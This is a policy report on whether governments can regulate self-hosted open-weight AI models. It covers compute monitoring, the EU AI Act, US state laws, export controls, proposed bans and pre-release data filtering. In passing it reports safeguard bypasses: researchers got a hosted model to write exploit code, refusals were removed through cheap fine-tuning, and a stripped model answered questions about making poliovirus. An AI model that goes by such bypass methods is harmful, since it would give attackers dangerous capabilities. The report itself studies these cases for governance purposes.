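Purchases of data-centre chips are a better signal than the electricity they use. Yang and Armour compared four types of hardware and found that, for the same output, the chips cost $24,000 to $34,000 and their electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites a price of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip for Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. At that price, the 32 chips in our higher estimate for 100 agents would cost about $1 million, and a seller could reasonably ask who wanted them and why. Tracking purchases would not help with gaming cards, which millions of people buy, or with rented chips.

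Cloud bills can expose people who use computing without paying for it. According to Microsoft, criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts have run up charges of more than $300,000, and an account's owner is likely to notice a bill of that size. If the criminal pays, the bill won't alert anyone. The cloud company would have to know what a normal customer of that kind looks like, and customer identity records would help only if they were genuine.

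### What a perfect detector would still miss

Even if an authority knew exactly how much AI computation every building and cloud customer performed, it could not pick out people making abusive images, asking for advice on a weapon, harassing someone or writing personalised fraud. A single gaming card is enough for any of these. The authority would also miss most written propaganda. Even an attack on 30 organisations might require only one rented server for a few days, and a small company might use the same amount of computing to test a new product.

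The authority could see the computation used by a campaign against thousands of networks, or by 10,000 agents in one building, but could not tell from the amount that anything was wrong. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long sessions with agents now dominate commercial inference. Most large users that a detector flagged would therefore be innocent, and investigators would need other evidence to identify those who were not.

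The amount of computation is also a poor guide to how severe a harm is. A biological weapon could kill far more people than a fraud campaign, yet generating the advice for making the weapon might take less computation than running the campaign. Ord exempted this kind of case from the argument that heavy inference limits small users.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with secure processors that could verify or restrict how the chips are used. They concede that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing, but they think the system could govern the most powerful models, which are likely to pose the greatest risks. This is a good argument for monitoring the companies that train such models, but it is less convincing once the weights are public, because a user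 can then run a model close to the frontier on eight chips.

The boundary between noticeable and unnoticeable harms will also move. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses an economic model to show how steadily more people find an AI ability worth acquiring as it gets cheaper. Gomes cites an estimate that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by 40% a year. At that rate, 100 agents that need 54 kilowatts today would need about 10 kilowatts in five years, even if the models became no more efficient.

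## Do training-compute thresholds and the EU AI Act cover someone running a downloaded model?

Training-compute thresholds put no duty on someone who runs a downloaded model, because they apply to whoever trained it. But the EU's AI Act also has rules that depend on what people use AI for, and some of these apply fully to self-hosted models. A company that sorts job applications with a self-hosted model will have many obligations under the Act, while a hobbyist running the same model on the same hardware has almost none.

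### What a threshold does

A threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The EU uses 10^25 FLOP. The United States used 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, since revoked, and in the AI Diffusion Rule, a short-lived export regulation.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. Regulators can then ask questions while the model is still in training. Early notice is especially useful for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the weights after release.

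Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* because compute correlates with a model's abilities, and so with the harm it could do. Developers can calculate compute before training and outsiders can verify it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A high threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford that much compute. They recommend thresholds only as a first filter. Crossing one should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should then help decide what precautions the developer must take.

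Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that compute thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and likely to fail. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because developers find ways to make models more capable without more training compute. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*. Users can widen this gap between training compute and capability by using more compute on each answer, as Ord pointed out.

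A first filter can still work despite this objection if the regulator has another way to identify the models the filter misses, as the EU does. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But the Commission would have to notice such models one at a time, and there will be more of them each year. Ansari estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes about 10^24 two years later.

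The 10^25 FLOP threshold also no longer singles out a handful of exceptional models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would let regulators concentrate on fewer models, but it would also release some powerful open-weight models from safety duties unless the Commission designated them individually.

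Some developers may try to stay under a threshold. Ansari lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model into a larger one, and using extra inference to make up for less training. The Commission's counting rules largely deal with the first three, because a developer who builds on existing weights must count the compute that trained them. The rules do not count the inference that users run later.

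They also make an exception for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger one. The developer must count the computation used to generate private training data for the student, but not the computation used to train the larger model. This matters for self-hosting because distillation is a common way to make a good small model.

Even without distillation, models that fit on a gaming card rarely come near the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By the Commission's formula, a model with 3 billion active parameters, like the small Qwen model described earlier, would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach it. Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, would need only about 30 trillion, a realistic amount for a large developer. The threshold therefore mainly affects developers of models that people run on servers.

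### What the EU requires of model developers

Under the AI Act, a developer is a "provider" if it places a model on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free. Uploading the weights to a public hub counts as placing the model on the market, and the European Commission treats the developer, not the hub, as the provider.

The Act's rules for models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

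Providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties. They must

- keep technical documentation for regulators,
- give information to companies that build products on the model,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to perform the first two duties. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not need to appoint a representative there.

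Many open-weight models do not qualify for this exemption. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. This excludes licences limited to research and licences that require companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The Commission does allow proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses, and providers may verify users before they download the weights.

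The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then meet every duty on the list, and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way of meeting the duties.

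These duties are supposed to last for the model's whole life. That suits hosted models better than open ones, because people who have downloaded the weights don't have to install a safer version. Protecting the weights from theft also has little point once anyone can download them. For open models, most of the benefit to the public must therefore come from what the provider does before release.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

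### Four people with a downloaded model

The Act also has rules for providers of "AI systems", the products and tools that people build around models, and for "deployers", who use those systems. Together with the rules for models, these rules give quite different results for four people.

| Person | Role under the Act | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist using a model privately | None | None under the Act | |
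| A company screening job applicants | Deployer, and also provider if it built the tool | Human oversight, logs and notices to applicants; a builder must also test and document the tool | December 2, 2027 |
| Someone who lightly fine-tunes a model | Usually not a provider of the model | None for the fine-tuning; other duties depend on how they use the result | |
| A foreign developer who publishes weights | Provider of the model | Copyright policy and training-data summary; safety duties too if the model poses systemic risk | August 2, 2025 for new models |

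The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist therefore has no duties under the Act when using a model to write stories, organise family photographs or get medical advice. The exclusion no longer applies if the hobbyist starts using the model for paid work, though most ordinary work, such as drafting emails, brings few duties.

Other laws still apply to private use. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It added a ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm. The ban on use applies to deployers, so it probably does not cover a hobbyist acting privately.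 But criminal law can apply to the same conduct whether or not the person acts professionally.

The amendment may affect hobbyists more through the people who supply their software, because it also forbids providers to offer systems intended for making such images, or systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. According to the amendment's introductory text, precautions should account for users who bypass them "without significant technical modification". A publisher of open image software could remove abusive pictures from the training data, which would protect every copy to some extent. A separate filter that users can switch off in a settings file looks like a much weaker precaution. The text also says that what a provider must do to correct misuse after release should depend on how it distributed the system, and mentions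 open-source releases. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much to expect from a provider that has already given the weights away.

The company's position is very different because the Act classes AI for selecting job applicants as "high-risk", wherever the model runs. A deployer of such a tool must assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. If the company buys a finished screening service, the vendor has the provider's duties. If it builds its own tool around a downloaded model, the company takes on those duties too, so self-hosting to avoid a vendor can create more legal work. It must manage the tool's risks, check the quality of the data, test the tool's accuracy, write technical documentation and complete a formal assessment before using it.

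These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and employment law prohibits discrimination. Authorities can enforce all of these rules without monitoring the company's chips, by responding to complaints from rejected applicants or employees, demanding the company's records and questioning its managers.

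Someone who lightly fine-tunes a model will almost never become its provider. The European Commission usually counts a modifier as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Someone who does become a provider must document only the changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, they also take on all the safety duties.

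If Ergo's training took exactly 10^25 FLOP, the line would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or four days of computing on the 20,000 H100 chips in our earlier example. Fine-tuning the model on a million tokens would take 6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × 10^6, or 3.3 × 10^17 FLOP. A modifier could do this ten million times before reaching the line. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and says the rule is mainly for the future.

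The test measures the amount of work, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's refusals can be one of the most harmful changes, and it can cost even less than in the Llama 2 experiment described earlier. Gomes cites another experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough, using OpenAI's own service. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because any threshold low enough to cover this kind of fine-tuning would also cover students and small businesses teaching a model their own vocabulary. A better test is what the modifier then does with the model. If they put it in a recruitment tool, for example, the high-risk rules apply however little fine-tuning they did.

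Keeping a heavily modified model in-house does not always avoid the rules either. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if an organisation uses it for internal processes that are essential to its products or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies cannot assume a model they never release is outside the Act. A private individual who modified a model for personal use would meet neither condition.

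A developer outside the EU has the same duties as a European one if it makes its weights available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. It must also appoint a representative in the EU unless the open-source exemption applies. It can avoid these duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. Someone who ignores the exclusion and downloads the weights for private use does not become a provider.

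Enforcement against a foreign developer depends largely on what it has to lose in Europe. A company with European customers has good reason to cooperate, but one with no staff, assets or sales there may ignore a fine, and its weights would probably remain available from servers outside Europe.

EU law therefore applies to local inference. The AI Act's duties depend on a person's role and purpose, so moving a model from a cloud service to a private computer does not remove them. The Act leaves purely private use almost unregulated, but other laws still apply to it.

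### California and New York

The two main American state laws on advanced AI depend more on training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. They must publish information about the model when they release it and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

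New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and focuses on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 puts duties on someone who runs or lightly fine-tunes downloaded weights. Both laws may also miss capable open-weight models trained with compute below their thresholds. Ord notes that the EU could start identifying models by their abilities rather than training compute under its existing law, but California could not under SB 53. For an American company that screens job applicants with a self-hosted model, the relevant laws are those on employment and discrimination.

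### Could a law regulate inference itself?

Some researchers want regulators to supervise how people run models as well as how they train them. Ansari's *Beyond Training* divides twenty possible mechanisms for this into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring includes counting tokens and identifying customers. Verification includes evidence of which model produced an answer. Enforcement includes filters, limits on use and the power to suspend a customer.

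Fifteen of the mechanisms already have a basis in commercial use. Two more could follow within about three years, including a secure part of a chip that attests to what is running. Another two need more research, and one, using the energy consumed by each request as evidence, remains speculative. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two.

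A mechanism can be available and still fail against someone who wants to avoid it, so Ansari also rated the mechanisms against people in four roles, each with low, medium or high resources. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a poorly resourced user of a hosted service, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that deployed a model itself, mainly because the state could run it outside any commercial platform.

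Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms as adequate against a deployer with few resources. This is reasonable for a small business that rents access to a model from a large provider. But self-hosting no longer requires the resources of a state, and someone with a gaming card and free software can do it too. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings don't cover local use and suggests governing the chips instead. The fifteen available mechanisms are therefore good evidence that a government could regulate inference by commercial providers, but almost no evidence that it could regulate inference at home.

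The proposals would also reduce users' privacy. Training thresholds avoid this problem because a regulator can check how much compute a company used for training without learning anything about the model's users. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and notes that it is unclear whether existing privacy law would permit monitoring detailed enough to be effective.

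Caparelli Piochi proposes a narrower plan that makes three additions to the EU's existing rules. Providers would declare the most reasoning a model can do per request, test its dangerous abilities at that maximum, and log its reasoning in high-risk applications. For open-weight models, a disclosure in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, would replace the declaration.

The testing proposal is useful for open-weight models because the developer can carry it out before release. But the developer can't enforce a maximum on the compute used after release, since users can run the model for as long as they like. The developer could instead test the model at several increasing amounts of compute and publish how quickly its dangerous abilities improve. If they were still improving at the largest amount tested, regulators would know that the model might be more dangerous when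 run for longer.

Logging could work on some self-hosted machines, because the EU will require it for high-risk uses. From December 2027, a company that uses an AI tool to screen applicants must keep the tool's logs, even if the model runs on a computer in its own office. The company has reason to comply because it has a registered name, its employees might report it and applicants might sue. A law could require a hobbyist to keep the same logs, but nobody could check without searching the computer.

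## Can governments restrict weights once they are public?

A government cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. It can make new copies harder to find and forbid companies to use the model, but the United States has so far done little of either. The one American rule intended to control weights exempted every model whose developer had published them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

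In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It added a new category, 4E091, to the list of items that need an export licence, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could move such weights to most places without a licence if they met security requirements. The agency would normally refuse licences for other recipients. The rule also applied to closed models that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology, but it put no new restrictions on using a model remotely.

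The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that thieves would copy stolen weights and pass them on. It gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains an advanced model's weights and so gains permanent access to everything the model can do.

A terrorist organisation could get the same permanent access by downloading an open-weight model. The agency still exempted these models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also concluded that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". With published weights, small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models for themselves. Fine-tuned versions of published models were also exempt if the extra training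 stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

Closed models weaker than the best published one were also exempt, since there was little reason to steal them. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out that the threshold would therefore rise with each stronger open model, releasing some closed models from control. If the rule were in force today, it would cover little more than the closed models of the previous three months, given the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December 2026.

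Gomes calls the exemption a paradox because it left most open development outside the controls. The criticism is fair if the rule was meant to keep dangerous abilities from the public. But the rule makes more sense as a defence against the theft of closed weights, which was most of what the agency said it could achieve. The agency expected foreign developers to keep releasing strong models, and thought controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective.

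Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because on May 13, 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect, the new administration told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries, but did not mention open weights. The Bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the text would stay in the regulations until the repeal was published. More than a year later, lawyers still described the government's position as non-enforcement.

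### Why export law leaves published information alone

The exemption followed the general principle that American export regulations mostly do not apply to software or technology that its owner has made public without limiting further distribution. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exception to the free-speech value of open access to information, and notes that American sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials".

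Export licensing is also hard to apply to public weights in practice. A licence lets officials check who will receive something and what they will do with it, but developers who publish weights don't choose who downloads them. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to identify their users, which would destroy open access and still do little about misuse inside the United States.

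The exception does not cover certain computer files for 3D-printing guns, which remain under export control even when someone posts them online, so the government could try to treat weights the same way. Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so courts might object. Even if courts allowed this, the change would mostly affect people who upload weights, because someone who already had a copy and kept it at home would not be exporting anything.

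### Switching off a hosted model

In June 2026 the government showed how much more it can do when a company keeps the weights. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

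On June 12, Anthropic received an order to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to two models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Access returned on July 1, after a 19-day interruption. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier applied to every user at once, and none could remove it, as users of an open-weight model could.

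Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what had alarmed the government. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order took a popular product away from its customers while anyone with a copy of Kimi could still use it to write the exploit code. Cody similarly argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

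The government had a doubtful legal claim over the hosted model, although it could switch that model off within hours. The order treated sending prompts to a model as an export of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel, because the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued on these grounds. The government's claim over the weights themselves is stronger, because giving them to a foreigner probably does count as releasing technology, according to Harvard Law Review. But the exception for published material removes that claim at about the moment when recall becomes impossible.

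The episode probably made open weights more attractive abroad. Foreign businesses that relied on Fable lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, while a business running its own copy of Kimi did not face that risk. *Where the Weight Lies*, by Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), examines what a ban on open-weight models would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. The June order gives other governments a reason to resist such a ban.

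### The dispute over Chinese models

American officials began talking about restricting Chinese open models a few weeks later. In mid-July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which was among the world's top three models in independent rankings, and promised to publish its weights on July 27. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table".

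Uren cites Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, and the researcher Nathan Lambert as doubting that distillation explained Kimi's performance. If Chinese developers could build similar models without distillation, action against it would slow them much less.

Neither of Bessent's threats would do much about private copies. The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Listing Moonshot could cut it off from American chips and software, but would not stop Americans from downloading weights that it gives away. Sanctions could go further by forbidding business with the company, which might make a model hub such as Hugging Face unwilling to host its weights, although the hub could argue that weights are exempt as informational materials. Either measure could still reduce the number of future open models by making it harder for Moonshot to train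 them.

These threats did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November.

Opponents of restrictions organised quickly. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models, while there was also talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese ones. Some critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban. *Responsibility follows control* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

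Some signatories had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Meta publishes its own models. But they also have a good strategic argument. An August 2026 essay in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead universities, start-ups and governments around the world to build on Chinese models instead. This argument has less force against a measure that restricts only Chinese models.

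Congress has focused on companies. In April the Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for building products on Chinese models. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) described the use of these models as a threat to critical infrastructure. Some government departments had already banned Chinese models, but a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot in July noted that private companies could still use them.

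The chairmen published their report on November 20. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, they found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, good and easy to customise, and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. Even if these recommendations became law, most businesses and all private individuals could keep using Kimi.

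The chairmen were mainly worried about American dependence on China and about flaws or hidden behaviour in the models. Barring government contractors from using the models addresses those worries fairly well, because the contractors are the people at risk and have good reason to comply. It would do almost nothing to stop someone who wants to misuse a model. A complete ban on Chinese weights would not do much more while American ones remained available. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was only 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi in December, so an offender who had to switch would lose about three months of progress.

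China may end up restricting its own models. Uren mentioned reports in July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Chinese companies had published weights partly to win acceptance overseas, and the government had promoted AI as a global public good. Uren doubts the government will remain comfortable giving the public powerful hacking tools whose safeguards are easy to remove. The November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Beijing had not blocked such releases by then. A Chinese ban could affect future models much more than any American ban, because Beijing can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes the weights.

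### Could a ban work?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the most developed case for banning some open models. MacCarthy thinks banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but wants the government to test them and outlaw those that fail. People mostly get weights from hubs such as Hugging Face, or use them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and American law applies to all of these companies. A ban would therefore push a dangerous model onto the dark web, where it would be unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

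The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a ban would stop legitimate American users while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". That is about right for a small model. The 18-gigabyte compressed weights of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B take about two and a half minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. Kimi K3.1 Pro would take more than three hours, but it would fit on a single two-terabyte drive. A government that tested a model after its release would almost certainly finish too late to prevent copying.

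Experience with hubs supports both sides. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download it through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another. Meta sent takedown notices, but the weights continued to circulate. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from its Hugging Face page. Users soon uploaded another copy there, as the licence allowed. A legal ban would have let the authorities demand that copy's removal too, and most people would then have had to look elsewhere.

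People who wanted the weights could have looked on ModelScope, a large hub that Alibaba runs in China, or on BitTorrent, which needs no hub. MacCarthy is right that most people go through Hugging Face or an American cloud company, but wrong to suggest that bad actors would have to. A hub would also have trouble recognising altered copies, because changing a single weight produces a different file. Model fingerprints could help, but the hub would need to check every upload.

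A ban could take several forms, which would affect companies, hobbyists and determined offenders differently.

| Measure | Companies | Hobbyists | Determined offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs must delete the weights | Most would choose another model | New users would have to search harder | Could use BitTorrent or a foreign hub |
| Clouds may not offer the model as a service | Would need to run it themselves | Would need suitable hardware | Could rent a server and upload the weights |
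| Businesses may not use the model | Most would comply | No effect | No effect |
| Nobody may possess the weights | Most would delete them | Some would delete them, and police could rarely check | Would face an extra charge if caught |

Companies would mostly obey a ban. They have contracts, auditors and employees who might report them, and the benefit of using a banned model would be small compared with the legal risk. A ban would also hurt them most. A ban on GLM 5.2, for example, would have left Hugging Face with fewer ways to investigate its July break-in. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues on similar grounds for a healthy mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that fail in their aims and do serious harm.

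The effect on hobbyists would depend on how easy the banned model was to find. Many people install models by choosing from a list in a program such as Ollama, and would probably pick another if one disappeared. Removing a model from these lists could prevent some impulsive misuse, such as making abusive images of a classmate, where a few hours of extra effort might put someone off, but only if the models still listed were less suitable. Hobbyists who already had the banned model could keep using it, and finding them would require searching private computers.

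A ban would affect determined offenders the least. Someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to worry about downloading illegal weights, and a foreign intelligence service would not be subject to the ban. The ban might still cause some trouble for an offender who wanted to use the largest models, which need rented servers. Cloud companies could easily stop selling access to Kimi as a ready-made service, but they would find it much harder to notice a customer who uploaded the weights to an ordinary rented server.

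MacCarthy compares restricting public weights to gun control and to laws against child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some offenders ignore them. The second comparison is closer, because images, like weights, are easy to copy. It supports the claim that a ban can be worth having even if some people evade it. But a ban on weights would burden innocent people much more, because most people who possess a capable model would be using it for ordinary work, whereas people who possess abusive images harm the children in them. MacCarthy also gives no estimate of how many harmful users a ban would deter.

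The deterrence needed depends on the harm. If thousands of casual users each do a little damage, stopping most of them removes most of the damage. If the danger is that one capable group will use a model to help make a biological weapon, stopping nearly everyone else achieves very little. A ban is therefore least effective against the harms its supporters most often cite to justify it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. Whether or not the answer was useful, someone intent on starting a pandemic would have strong reasons to look for a banned model outside Hugging Face.

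MacCarthy accepts that companies, servers and customers outside American jurisdiction are the main obstacle, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow, technical risks that both governments want to avoid. Requiring safety tests for entry to the American market would give Washington something to bargain with. The plan seems plausible for a company like Moonshot, which sells access to its models as well as giving them away, but it would have less influence on a developer with no American customers.

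Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Model hubs and cloud providers are useful chokepoints for companies and casual users. The developer is the only dependable chokepoint for determined offenders, and only until it publishes the weights.

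## What can be decided before the weights are released?

The release of a model's weights cannot be undone. Before release, the developer holds every copy, so any change it makes to the weights reaches everyone who later downloads them. After release, each user decides what to change in their own copy. A developer who is unsure about a model therefore has good reason to wait, since it can still release the weights later.

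Some people who download the weights will be much more skilled than the average customer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai, distinguishes ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like the original developer's. Ordinary users do not need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can remove them once and publish the altered copy. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that its users were increasingly publishing altered versions. Before release, a developer therefore needs to ask what the most capable group could do with the weights.

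### Options short of full release

The simplest option is to withhold the weights and offer the model only as a hosted service. This keeps all the host's controls but denies people the benefits of running the model themselves, which are greatest in countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unsupervised tools. This is plausible for office workers whose employer bans chatbots, but less so when a developer withholds one dangerous model and many others remain available.

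A developer can also release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. According to the framework it co-wrote, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then other customers gained access, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety tests. Defenders could therefore use the model before attackers had a copy, and Z.ai could still have decided not to publish the weights.

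Vetted users can receive either access to a hosted model or a copy of the weights. A copy is more useful to researchers who study a model's internal workings, but unlike hosted access, it allows any recipient to leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep its best one closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. The weaker model must remain safe after other people have improved it. Casper and colleagues point out that a little extra training, or more reasoning on each question, can make a model much more capable than advertised.

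The last option is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model before releasing it. This is attractive because every copy would include the protection.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training changes how a finished model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so users who control the weights can train the refusals away. Filtering removes documents from the data before training, so the model never learns what they contain.

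O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering lasts longer. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model and removed material related to biological weapons from the data for the others. Because the models were otherwise alike, this is much better evidence than a comparison of different companies' products.

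The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In a more selective version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. This check added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

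O'Brien and colleagues then measured what the models knew with an existing set of multiple-choice questions about biology. The questions are fairly harmless but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. They were also easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no apparent loss in subjects outside biology.

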